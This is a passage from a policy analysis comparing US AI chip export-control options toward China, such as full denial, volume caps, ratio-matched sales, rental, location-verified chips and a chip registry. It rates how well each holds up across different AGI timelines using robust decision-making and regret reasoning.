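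For chip controls, a regret ceiling is the better starting point because it excludes luck that the controls can't affect. Like minimax regret, though, it depends on which policies are being compared. A floor is worth adding if falling below it would mean something specific, such as losing the ability to defend Taiwan.

### What exists for chip controls

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no complete robust decision-making study of chip controls and no published regret table for them.

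Robust decision-making can be applied to secret and military subjects such as chip export controls. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) used it to study which mix of munitions the US military should buy, and found one strategy that was robust across a wide range of futures. A regret table can also be simple enough to fit on a slide, as van der Ploeg (2017) showed for climate policy. If climate scientists are right, failing to tax carbon has a regret of 17% of a year's world GDP, and if the deniers are right, taxing it has a regret of 7%. Minimax regret therefore favours the tax, and so does expected value unless the deniers have more than about a 70% chance of being right.

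People have proposed the method for AI policy since at least 2023. One proposal would simulate AI developers, regulators and the public as separate agents and test policies in tens of thousands of futures. Another, from this year, would set up a consultancy to run such models for think tanks. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also describes AI regulation as a problem of deep uncertainty. It recommends that governments be able to act early and adjust their rules quickly.

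*GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to simulating the controls themselves. It uses language models to predict which of 34 kinds of actor a policy will affect and whether it will help or harm them, and checks the predictions against evidence. Its running example is the October 2022 chip controls. A single model trained on past records predicted the effects at least as well as a group of models playing separate actors. The benchmark tests predictions about policies as governments wrote them and doesn't compare alternative chip controls across AGI dates. It might help estimate how companies and governments respond to new rules, but there are no records yet of how China would respond in 2031.

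RAND has also run crisis exercises about AGI. In the exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants respond to a crisis with a simulated national security adviser in charge. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran another scenario four times. Such exercises can show what officials might overlook, but four runs are too few to map the conditions under which a policy fails. The Stimson Center's *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams* proposes that people and AI systems look for ways adversaries could exploit technology policies, including export controls, which would help with the third step, finding failures.

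### What the missing study would contain

The study would need ranges for at least five uncertain inputs. Existing estimates provide some of them.

| Uncertain input | What the range should cover |
|---|---|
| AGI date | Every year from 2027 to 2050, and later or never |
| Chinese output | About 93,000 to 240,000 B300 equivalents in 2026, then anything from slow growth to more than doubling every year |
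| Smuggling | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, then different levels of enforcement |
| Returns to compute | From a small benefit to a decisive one |
| Chinese response | Import limits, faster investment in chipmaking and retaliation |

The output range for 2026 comes from the two forecasts of Huawei's production that IFP averaged, plus IFP's 50% allowance for other Chinese companies. The smuggling range is Epoch AI's 90% interval.

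Returns to compute are harder to represent, because people disagree about the form of the relationship as well as the numbers. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argues that Chinese companies can still train state-of-the-art models on the weaker chips that the controls allow. Harithas expected that frontier training would eventually need more chips than China could gather. A third view is that the most important factor is how many copies of an AI system a country can run, so each additional chip helps a little. The study should include a model for each view.

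Even within one model, the result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. The rough conversion used earlier assumes that training costs fall fourfold a year, which makes a 31-fold compute advantage worth about 30 months. If costs fell tenfold a year, the same advantage would be worth only 18 months.

A full study needs to let China's response vary with the policy being tested, because the main argument against withholding chips is that it speeds up Chinese chipmaking. China could also retaliate outside the chip industry, so the study should not limit its response to building more factories. *Modeling the Path of Structural Strategic Deterrence* (2025) simulates Chinese restrictions on rare earths lasting three, five or ten years and recommends extending them to components of AI chips.

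The list of policies should include full denial, capped sales and open sales, with several cap sizes and with remote access either open or closed. It should also include policies that change according to a written rule. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* points out that the present controls don't protect America's compute advantage over China. A rule could instead adjust the cap every year to keep that advantage above a chosen level, such as ten to one. In the model, each rule should take effect only after the delays estimated earlier.

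The study would also need to measure success in several ways. CSIS describes a wider compute gap as a means to an end, so the study should also estimate how far ahead the United States would be when AGI arrived. Chatham House stresses how quickly a country puts AI to use and gains from it. Other measures could include American income, China's dependence on foreign chips, and the risk of war or of losing control of AI systems.

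Combining these into a single score would hide the disagreements. In the 2003 demonstration, one plan had only mild regret in almost every future when the measure was human development in rich countries. When the measure covered the whole world and included the environment, the same plan did terribly in futures where economic growth outpaced the fall in pollution per unit of output.

Computing time shouldn't be an obstacle. Testing 20 policies in 5,000 futures would take 100,000 runs, which an ordinary laptop could handle if the model were simple. Getting people who disagree about the controls to accept the same list of inputs, policies and measures would probably take longer. Lempert and colleagues used RAND experts as stand-ins for the people in the environmental debate. They said governments shouldn't act on the results, partly because the real parties hadn't taken part.

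### Whether a model built on guesses is useful

Critics can object that thousands of runs make guesses look like evidence. In the invented example, full denial meets the floor in 25% of cases, but that figure comes entirely from the choice to vary one payoff between 20 and 60. A range of 30 to 70 would have given 50%. More runs would only estimate the same arbitrary number more precisely. The model could also be wrong in a way that affects every run.

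A model built on guesses shows "how the world would behave if the various guesses were correct", as Bankes wrote in 1993 in a passage quoted by Lempert and colleagues. Varying the guesses shows which of them affect the decision. In 2007, when Congress was considering whether to renew federal terrorism insurance, RAND ran a model with 17 uncertain inputs. Two of them most affected whether the programme would save taxpayers money, according to the 2013 brief: the chance of a very large attack and how much Congress would later pay to uninsured owners.

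The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the programme would be costly, but had assumed that Congress would pay those owners nothing. Almost any other assumption reversed the result. RAND's model couldn't predict what a future Congress would do either, but it showed that the official conclusion depended on an assumption many people found unrealistic.

A very small model can do something similar for chip controls. In the earlier invented example, Chinese output grows by 40% a year while the United States sells China 300,000 B300 equivalents a year from 2027. The model can calculate how fast Chinese output would have to grow without those sales for China to end up with more chips in total than it would with them.

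| AGI arrives at the end of | Yearly growth above which withholding gives China more chips |
|---|---|
| 2029 | 84% |
| 2033 | 49% |
| 2035 | 44% |
| 2040 | 41% |

If AGI arrives in 2029, withholding chips leaves China with fewer chips than selling them would, unless withholding them more than doubles the growth rate of Chinese output. Few critics of the controls would claim an effect that large so soon. If growth rose to 50%, China would still have about a third fewer chips in 2029 than with the sales, but by 2040 it would have about twice as many. An official who is confident that AGI will arrive by 2029 can therefore largely ignore the dispute over Chinese investment, at least on this measure, while for one who expects AGI in 2040 it matters more than almost anything else in the model.

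These thresholds also depend on the invented numbers, but anyone can change those numbers and see how the thresholds move. Calculating them also doesn't require an estimate of how likely 50% growth is. So the objection, though strong against a study that reports the percentage of futures in which a policy succeeds, is much weaker against one that reports the conditions under which the policy fails.

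The method does not automatically protect against surprises that the model leaves out. Lempert and colleagues asked their stand-ins to think of surprises that would make the best plan fail, then added three to the model: a technological leap, a global epidemic and a future generation that cares about none of the things people value today. The plan survived all three, but the researchers thought the group could have found one that made it fail if given more time. For chip controls, the best people to ask would be critics of the policy and engineers who know the Chinese chip industry.

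## Which versions of the controls hold up across timelines

Until someone runs such a study, officials have to compare the real proposals using compute estimates, less than a year of experience with the 2026 rules, and a lot of argument. At least seven versions of the controls have serious supporters, and some people would drop chip controls entirely. Most of these supporters care mainly about American security, so the ratings here start from that aim. People who care more about global safety or sales would rank the policies differently.

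### Full denial, including remote access

In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) analysis, McGuire calls a ban on all AI chip exports to China the simplest and most effective policy. Selling the chips brings modest profits to a few chip companies, but it gives other American technology companies stronger Chinese competitors and may strengthen China's military.

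The November 2026 rule was the first to cover compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the industry reacted within about a week. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Nanos and colleagues add that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and banks have paused loans for related projects.

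SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule took effect, according to a news aggregator's summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If spent entirely on B300 servers at IFP's price, that money would have bought about 190,000 chips, slightly more than China's expected output for 2026. China has probably lost much less compute than that, because cloud contracts also pay for electricity, buildings and profit, some of the customers may not be Chinese, and delayed business may resume once BIS grants licences.

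SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese laboratories may move their training home and keep running models overseas. That would make sense, because a company can run a model from many small data centres that each stay under the rule's threshold, but a large training run is much harder to split.

On short timelines, full denial does better than any looser policy if the government can enforce it. Cutting off rented compute also works faster than withholding chips. Operators with large Chinese tenants must have a licence by February, so refusing one could affect Chinese developers even if AGI arrives later in 2027. Full denial should also do well on medium timelines.

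It does worst on long timelines, because it gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market for decades. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests another slow effect: scarce chips and uncertain access to closed models may have made models that people can run and adapt themselves more valuable. China leads in such models, and nobody can recall them once they spread.

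Full denial would fail on any timeline if it were poorly enforced, because a ban that didn't stop most chip smuggling and rental would damage trust and gain little. BIS could lift the ban in a day, but Beijing might then limit purchases itself, as this year's H200 licences showed.

### Strict equipment controls with looser chip sales

Some analysts would sell China more chips but keep it from buying the machines that make them. "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish," according to *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a commentary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank. ITIF opposed even the 2025 restrictions on the weaker H20 chip, which Nvidia expected to cost it $5.5 billion. ITIF argues that American chip companies need foreign sales to pay for their next designs, and that a ban gives those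 sales to Huawei.

The best case for equipment controls comes from McGuire (2025), who rejects chip controls. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire told a congressional subcommittee that machines account for 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced chip factory. Five American, Dutch and Japanese companies hold 80–85% of the equipment market. A factory with only Chinese machines could probably make nothing better than the 90-nanometre chips that first went on sale in 2004. ASML's chief executive said in December 2024 that China would need 10 to 15 years, or until 2034 to 2039, to match the company's most advanced machines. If that is right, equipment controls could keep working through the medium band and some way into the long one.

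A rule that blocks new machines takes about five years to affect AI models, but a ban on servicing might work sooner. Allied companies still keep staff at advanced Chinese factories. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines running without ASML's help, and SMIC depends on those machines. If the machines began to fail within a year, Chinese developers might notice a shortage of new chips by 2028 or 2029. Nobody outside the factories knows how many spare parts they have stored or how much their own engineers can repair.

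The looser chip sales are a disadvantage if AGI comes soon, because the chips would be running in China by the end of 2027. The package as a whole therefore works poorly on short timelines and best on long ones.

Controls on chipmaking equipment also depend on the Netherlands and Japan. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) reports that ASML has serviced equipment in China and that Tokyo Electron has sold key inputs to Chinese firms. FDD wants Washington to raise the possibility of restricting any equipment that contains American technology, wherever the seller is. The United States already claims that power but exempts key allies, and McGuire would suspend the exemptions until those allies' rules match American ones.

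Washington has asked its allies to give up Chinese business for the sake of security, and they may not see why they should continue if American companies are selling China chips. Phillips-Robins (2025) gives this warning in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, and also says that letting Nvidia take customers from Huawei works best alongside tougher equipment controls. Each policy is more useful with the other, but the chip sales make it harder for Washington to persuade its allies to keep giving up Chinese business.

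The US government can stop chip sales again if AGI starts to look close, but relaxing the equipment controls would be much harder to undo.

### Sales capped by volume

The government justifies the January 2026 rule by saying that selling H200s under controlled conditions will "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department put it in BIS's announcement.

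Phillips-Robins makes a more careful case for a cap, arguing that the number of chips China can buy matters far more than which chips they are. A licence can specify a number and an expiry date, and officials can revoke it at any time. The Trump administration announced deals for millions of chips in the Gulf but six months later approved 35,000. It could release chips to China just as slowly and ask for something in return each time, such as rare earth shipments. A few hundred thousand H200s would partly replace chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have smuggled or rented.

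McGuire calls the January rule "strategically incoherent". Its conditions would block almost every sale if BIS applied them faithfully, and would protect nothing if it applied them loosely. Exporters must certify that no American customer will wait longer for any AI chip, but high-bandwidth memory is so scarce that few could honestly promise this. They must also certify that Chinese buyers will keep the chips from the military, but the likely buyers include Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The Commerce Department has few ways to prove that any of these promises is false.

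CNAS (2026) also found the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* describes the rule as having tough guidelines but weak enforcement.

The charge is convincing against the promises about users but much weaker against the cap itself. Licensed shipments have to pass through the United States for testing, so officials can count the chips. They could enforce a cap of 100,000 on legal sales even if every promise about the buyers were worthless.

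The main problem is the size of the January cap. McGuire estimates that it allows about a million H200s and possibly another million of the older H100s. The first million would add 250% to the compute China could install in 2026 from its own chips. Under IFP's higher forecast of Chinese output, the increase would still be a little over 150%. If BIS later applied the 50% formula to Blackwell chips, China could buy 2.5 million GB300s in a year.

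The exported chips also use factory capacity that could make better ones. IFP calculates that each exported H200 displaces production of newer B200s with 1.7 times its performance. This lost production changes the balance of compute only slightly, and nearly all of the harm comes from what China gains. On IFP's earlier figures, selling a million H200s leaves the United States with a 12-fold advantage in new chips if factories have spare capacity, and about an 11-fold one if they don't.

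On short and medium timelines, how well the cap performs depends on its size. At 100,000 chips it is close to full denial, and at a million or more it starts to resemble open sales. On long timelines, a low cap earns little revenue and probably keeps few customers loyal. The policy would fail if lobbying raised the cap every year. CNAS thinks raising it would be easy because the administration can change the rule or approve sales above the threshold at any stage. The same discretion makes the cap easy to tighten, but it doesn't help recover chips already delivered.

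### Sales tied to what China can make

Writing in AI Frontiers in April, Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan proposed a stricter cap. American companies could sell China only chips that perform about as well as those China already makes in commercial quantities. Prototypes wouldn't count, so a Chinese company couldn't make better chips eligible for import by building a few samples. Total sales would have to leave the United States with about eight or nine times as much installed AI compute as China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below ten.

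This approach suits an official who doesn't know when AGI will arrive, because the limits are tied to China's chip industry instead of a forecast. But it requires knowing the present ratio, which nobody knows exactly. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that it is between 9 and 12. The table shows how much China's total compute could grow before sales stopped, if American compute stayed the same.

| True ratio today | Sales stop at 8 to 1 | Sales stop at 9 to 1 | Sales stop at 10 to 1 |
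|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 12.5% | None | None |
| 10 to 1 | 25% | 11% | None |
| 12 to 1 | 50% | 33% | 20% |

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about two million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The permitted sales therefore range from nothing to about a million H100 equivalents, and uncertainty about the true ratio matters at least as much as the choice of limit. Better intelligence would help, but estimates of Huawei's 2025 output alone ran from 200,000 chips (the Trump administration) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). AI Frontiers notes that spy agencies aren't set up to count commercial chips, and that a yearly estimate would leave any error uncorrected for a year. China could also gain by hiding production, which would make the American advantage look larger than it was.

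With a cautious estimate, the policy should do nearly as well as full denial on short timelines and better than a fixed cap on medium ones. On long timelines, once China can make plenty of good chips, the ratio falls below the limit and American sales stop, just when withholding chips achieves least. To avoid this, the rule would need an expiry date or a clause that ends the limit when Chinese production passes a certain level. The policy is easy to reverse in principle because sales adjust automatically, but any chips exported by mistake would stay in China for their working life.

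### Renting compute that stays under American control

Washington could let foreign customers rent chips in American or allied data centres instead of buying them. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) argues that renting would bring in years of revenue rather than a single payment. American cloud companies could check who their customers are and look for prohibited activities, such as very large training runs. The article is mostly about countries other than China, and suggests that Washington could bar China from renting. Just Security recommends renting compute to China as a more lasting source of influence than selling it chips.

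American law already permits something close to a rental policy, since Chinese companies can still use data centres in the United States from abroad. This may become more attractive to them now that renting in Malaysia is difficult. Full denial would end this access, while a rental policy would keep it and add checks on the customers.

Renting is the easiest of these policies to reverse, because a provider can switch a customer off the same day. In the invented two-stage example, holding first scored 65 points with a 10-point penalty for delay. Renting would beat that score if it otherwise did as well as open sales and the cut-off recovered more than 45 of the 60 points at stake on a short timeline. Recovering that much would be optimistic for chips that have already reached China, but may be realistic for rented ones.

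Cutting off a customer's access can't take back a model the customer has already trained and downloaded, though. On a short timeline, the government would have to act before the crucial training run finished, and cloud companies would have to recognize such a run. If they couldn't, the policy would amount to open sales, except that access would be easier to cut off. The policy looks better on medium and long timelines, since it earns money and leaves customers with no stock of chips. Beijing would still want its own chips, because it fears depending on a supplier that can cut off access.

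### Looser limits for chips that can prove where they are

All of these policies need a way to find out where chips go after delivery. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume officials can check who uses a chip, detect diversion through third countries and block access to equivalent compute through the cloud. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

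In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposes giving chip companies a reason to build security features into their chips. When Burga wrote the paper, a company in a middle-tier country could receive up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. Burga would cut this limit to 200 in places with a high risk of smuggling but restore it to 1,700 for chips with approved security features. To move 140,000 chips a year this way, the CNAS estimate for 2024, smugglers would need at least 83 shell companies under the higher limit and 700 under the lower one.

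The most practical feature is a location check, which many advanced chips can already support. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. The method reveals only a rough area. A smuggler can take a chip offline, but then it stops confirming its location, which is a warning. Harder features, such as a licence that slows the chip down when it expires, might need years of research.

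BIS did something similar in 2016, when it exempted certain sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it well enough. All the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard. BIS has since abolished the diffusion rule's tier system, which included the chip exemption Burga wanted to amend, but the idea would fit naturally into the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. An operator there could get its servers sooner if the servers reported their location. Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which Chatham House says would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorized locations.

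The checks can't replace a rule on remote access, because a chip that never leaves Malaysia passes every one of them even if a Chinese company is renting it. They also do nothing about the many chips already in China. Burga rules out using such features to justify selling more chips to China, because a determined government would have the time and skill to defeat them.

Within those limits, the proposal should help on every timeline. Its draft text would allow certification for location checks after 60 days, which is early enough even if AGI arrives in 2028. If somebody broke a security feature, BIS could revoke the certificate, and the restrictions would still be no looser than before. The proposal would fail if chip companies decided that the extra sales weren't worth the trouble.

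### A chip registry and inference-only data centres

Marsh's proposal in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* has more to do with a possible treaty than with winning a race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it as a guest post, and most of the group's staff tentatively agree with it. Marsh wants the United States to prepare for an agreement with China to limit AI development. Such an agreement could fail if each side suspects the other of hiding chips or using declared chips to train forbidden models.

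A registry would deal with hidden chips by listing every AI chip above a certain computing power, with its location and owner. The government could begin by using its existing powers to demand information from domestic companies. Intelligence agencies could find data centres abroad by their size and the heat they give off. A Chinese registry could later provide a cross-check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also suggests unique chip identifiers and a registry, but as a way to strengthen export controls, so the idea appeals to people with different aims.

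For declared chips, Marsh proposes equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. AI companies earn their revenue by running models, so they would fight an agreement that unplugged their chips, but this equipment would let them keep running models. The government would pay for the research, test the equipment in small data centres and train a few thousand installers and auditors. However, developers now train models partly on the models' own attempts at problems, so a data centre that only runs models could still produce training material for use elsewhere.

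The registry could be useful within a year or two, but the retrofits would probably be too late for AGI in 2028 and suit a medium timeline better. On a long timeline, starting early still helps, because there will be far more chips to find later and more of them will be Chinese. The government could drop either measure without lasting harm. If the two countries never reached an agreement, the retrofits would be mostly wasted, but the registry would still help catch smugglers.

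Marsh leaves export controls off the list of confident recommendations. A large American lead could push China towards a deal, or it could convince Washington that it doesn't need one. The effect depends on which government is more reluctant to make a deal, and nobody can be sure of that in advance.

### The case for dropping chip controls

Kumar (2025) argues in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* that the United States should give up chip controls entirely. Advanced chips only make AI cheaper, and China can also cut costs with more efficient software, cheaper engineers and abundant electricity. Many uses, such as facial recognition and logistics, don't need the best chips. Kumar adds that the controls have lost American companies a huge market, made chipmaking a matter of national pride in China and provoked retaliation.

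The argument about cost supports the controls more than it seems to. If controls double what China pays for compute, the same budget runs half as many AI systems, which is roughly what supporters of the controls want. Kumar also expects the benefits of the best models to level off, but the past year's progress makes that hard to believe. The success of Chinese models also doesn't show that China can do without American chips, since Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware, by the count in AI Frontiers. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

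Kumar's argument about Chinese investment is stronger. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* found in late 2024 that the controls had sped up China's replacement of foreign technology and led its companies to stockpile foreign equipment. But China's push for self-sufficiency began before the controls, as CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* also points out, so dropping them now might slow it only a little.

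Kumar also doubts that American companies would regain their market share if the controls ended, and Beijing's limits on H200 imports support that doubt. This weakens the commercial case for ending the controls, because most of the loss would be permanent either way.

Dropping chip controls would do badly on short timelines and probably on medium ones. It could be the best policy on a long timeline if China reopened its market and invested less in its own chips, but neither seems likely at present. Reimposed controls would take a year or more to affect new Chinese models. Even *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think* includes a note, added after a discussion with Erich Grunewald, that chip export controls probably would matter.

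### Features that help on every timeline, and whom they help

Knowing where the chips are helps nearly every policy, whenever AGI arrives. Governments need this information to catch smugglers under full denial, to measure the ratio under matched sales, and to show that neither side is cheating under a treaty. More enforcement staff would help for the same reasons. Tracking could put off Chinese buyers, since Beijing already warns about the security of American chips and would use any location-reporting feature to support those warnings. This matters little if the tracked chips go only to other countries.

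Allied agreement on equipment and servicing also looks useful in most futures, mainly for American security. On a short timeline it may achieve little, but American companies would lose few of their remaining sales.

Predictability also matters, although it conflicts somewhat with flexibility. ICLE wants controls that can adapt as the technology changes, while Chatham House says that Washington's reversals have made it hard for allies to plan. A rule that states in advance what would tighten or loosen it, as Moolenaar's does, could be both predictable and flexible.

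The policies rank differently depending on the aim. For American security, full denial ranks first on short and medium timelines, with matched sales close behind if officials can measure the ratio. An official unsure of the timeline might reasonably prefer matched sales and strict equipment controls, because they do less damage if AGI comes late.

People whose main concern is global safety would rank the registry and the retrofits first. They may want fewer chips in other countries as well as in China. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the spread of hardware could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all agreed they should, and recommends acting early instead of waiting for clearer signals. On that view, renting is much better than selling, even to friendly countries. But a large American lead could discourage an agreement or concentrate too much power in one country,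 so it is unclear where full denial would rank.

Commercial aims favour looser export controls, but American companies' interests differ. Nvidia gains most from selling chips, while cloud companies gain more from renting them out. AI developers lose when their Chinese competitors get more compute. Companies that sell to Southeast Asia have the most to gain from location checks, which could let them resume shipments that the November rule has interrupted.

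The final table rates the policies for American security. Ratings marked "measured" are based on something that has already happened, those marked "modelled" on calculations from compute estimates, and those marked "argued" on reasoning alone.

| Policy | Short timeline | Medium timeline | Long timeline | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full denial with remote access | Strong with good enforcement (modelled) | Strong with good enforcement (modelled) | Weak if it speeds up Chinese chipmaking (argued) | Easy in law, but Beijing limited H200 purchases afterwards (measured) |
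| Strict equipment controls, looser chip sales | Weak, because chips arrive first (modelled) | Mixed (argued) | Strong if allies join (argued) | Sales can stop, but chips and machines remain (argued) |
| Sales capped by volume | Good at 100,000 chips, poor at a million or more (modelled) | Same as short (modelled) | Fair, with little commercial gain under a low cap (argued) | Washington has reversed its licensing policy several times (measured) |
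| Sales matched to Chinese chips | Good with a cautious estimate of the ratio (modelled) | Good (argued) | Fair, if the limit expires (argued) | Automatic for new sales only (argued) |
| Renting compute | Mixed, depends on a timely cut-off (argued) | Good (argued) | Good, if Chinese companies accept it (argued) | Easiest, except for models already trained (argued) |
| Location checks for other countries | Useful for new chips (argued) | Useful (argued) | Useful (argued) | Easy (argued) |
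| Registry and inference-only retrofits | Registry useful, retrofits probably late (argued) | Useful (argued) | Useful (argued) | Easy (argued) |
| No chip controls | Very weak (modelled) | Weak (modelled) | Possibly best, if China reopens its market (argued) | Slow, and chips already sold remain (argued) |
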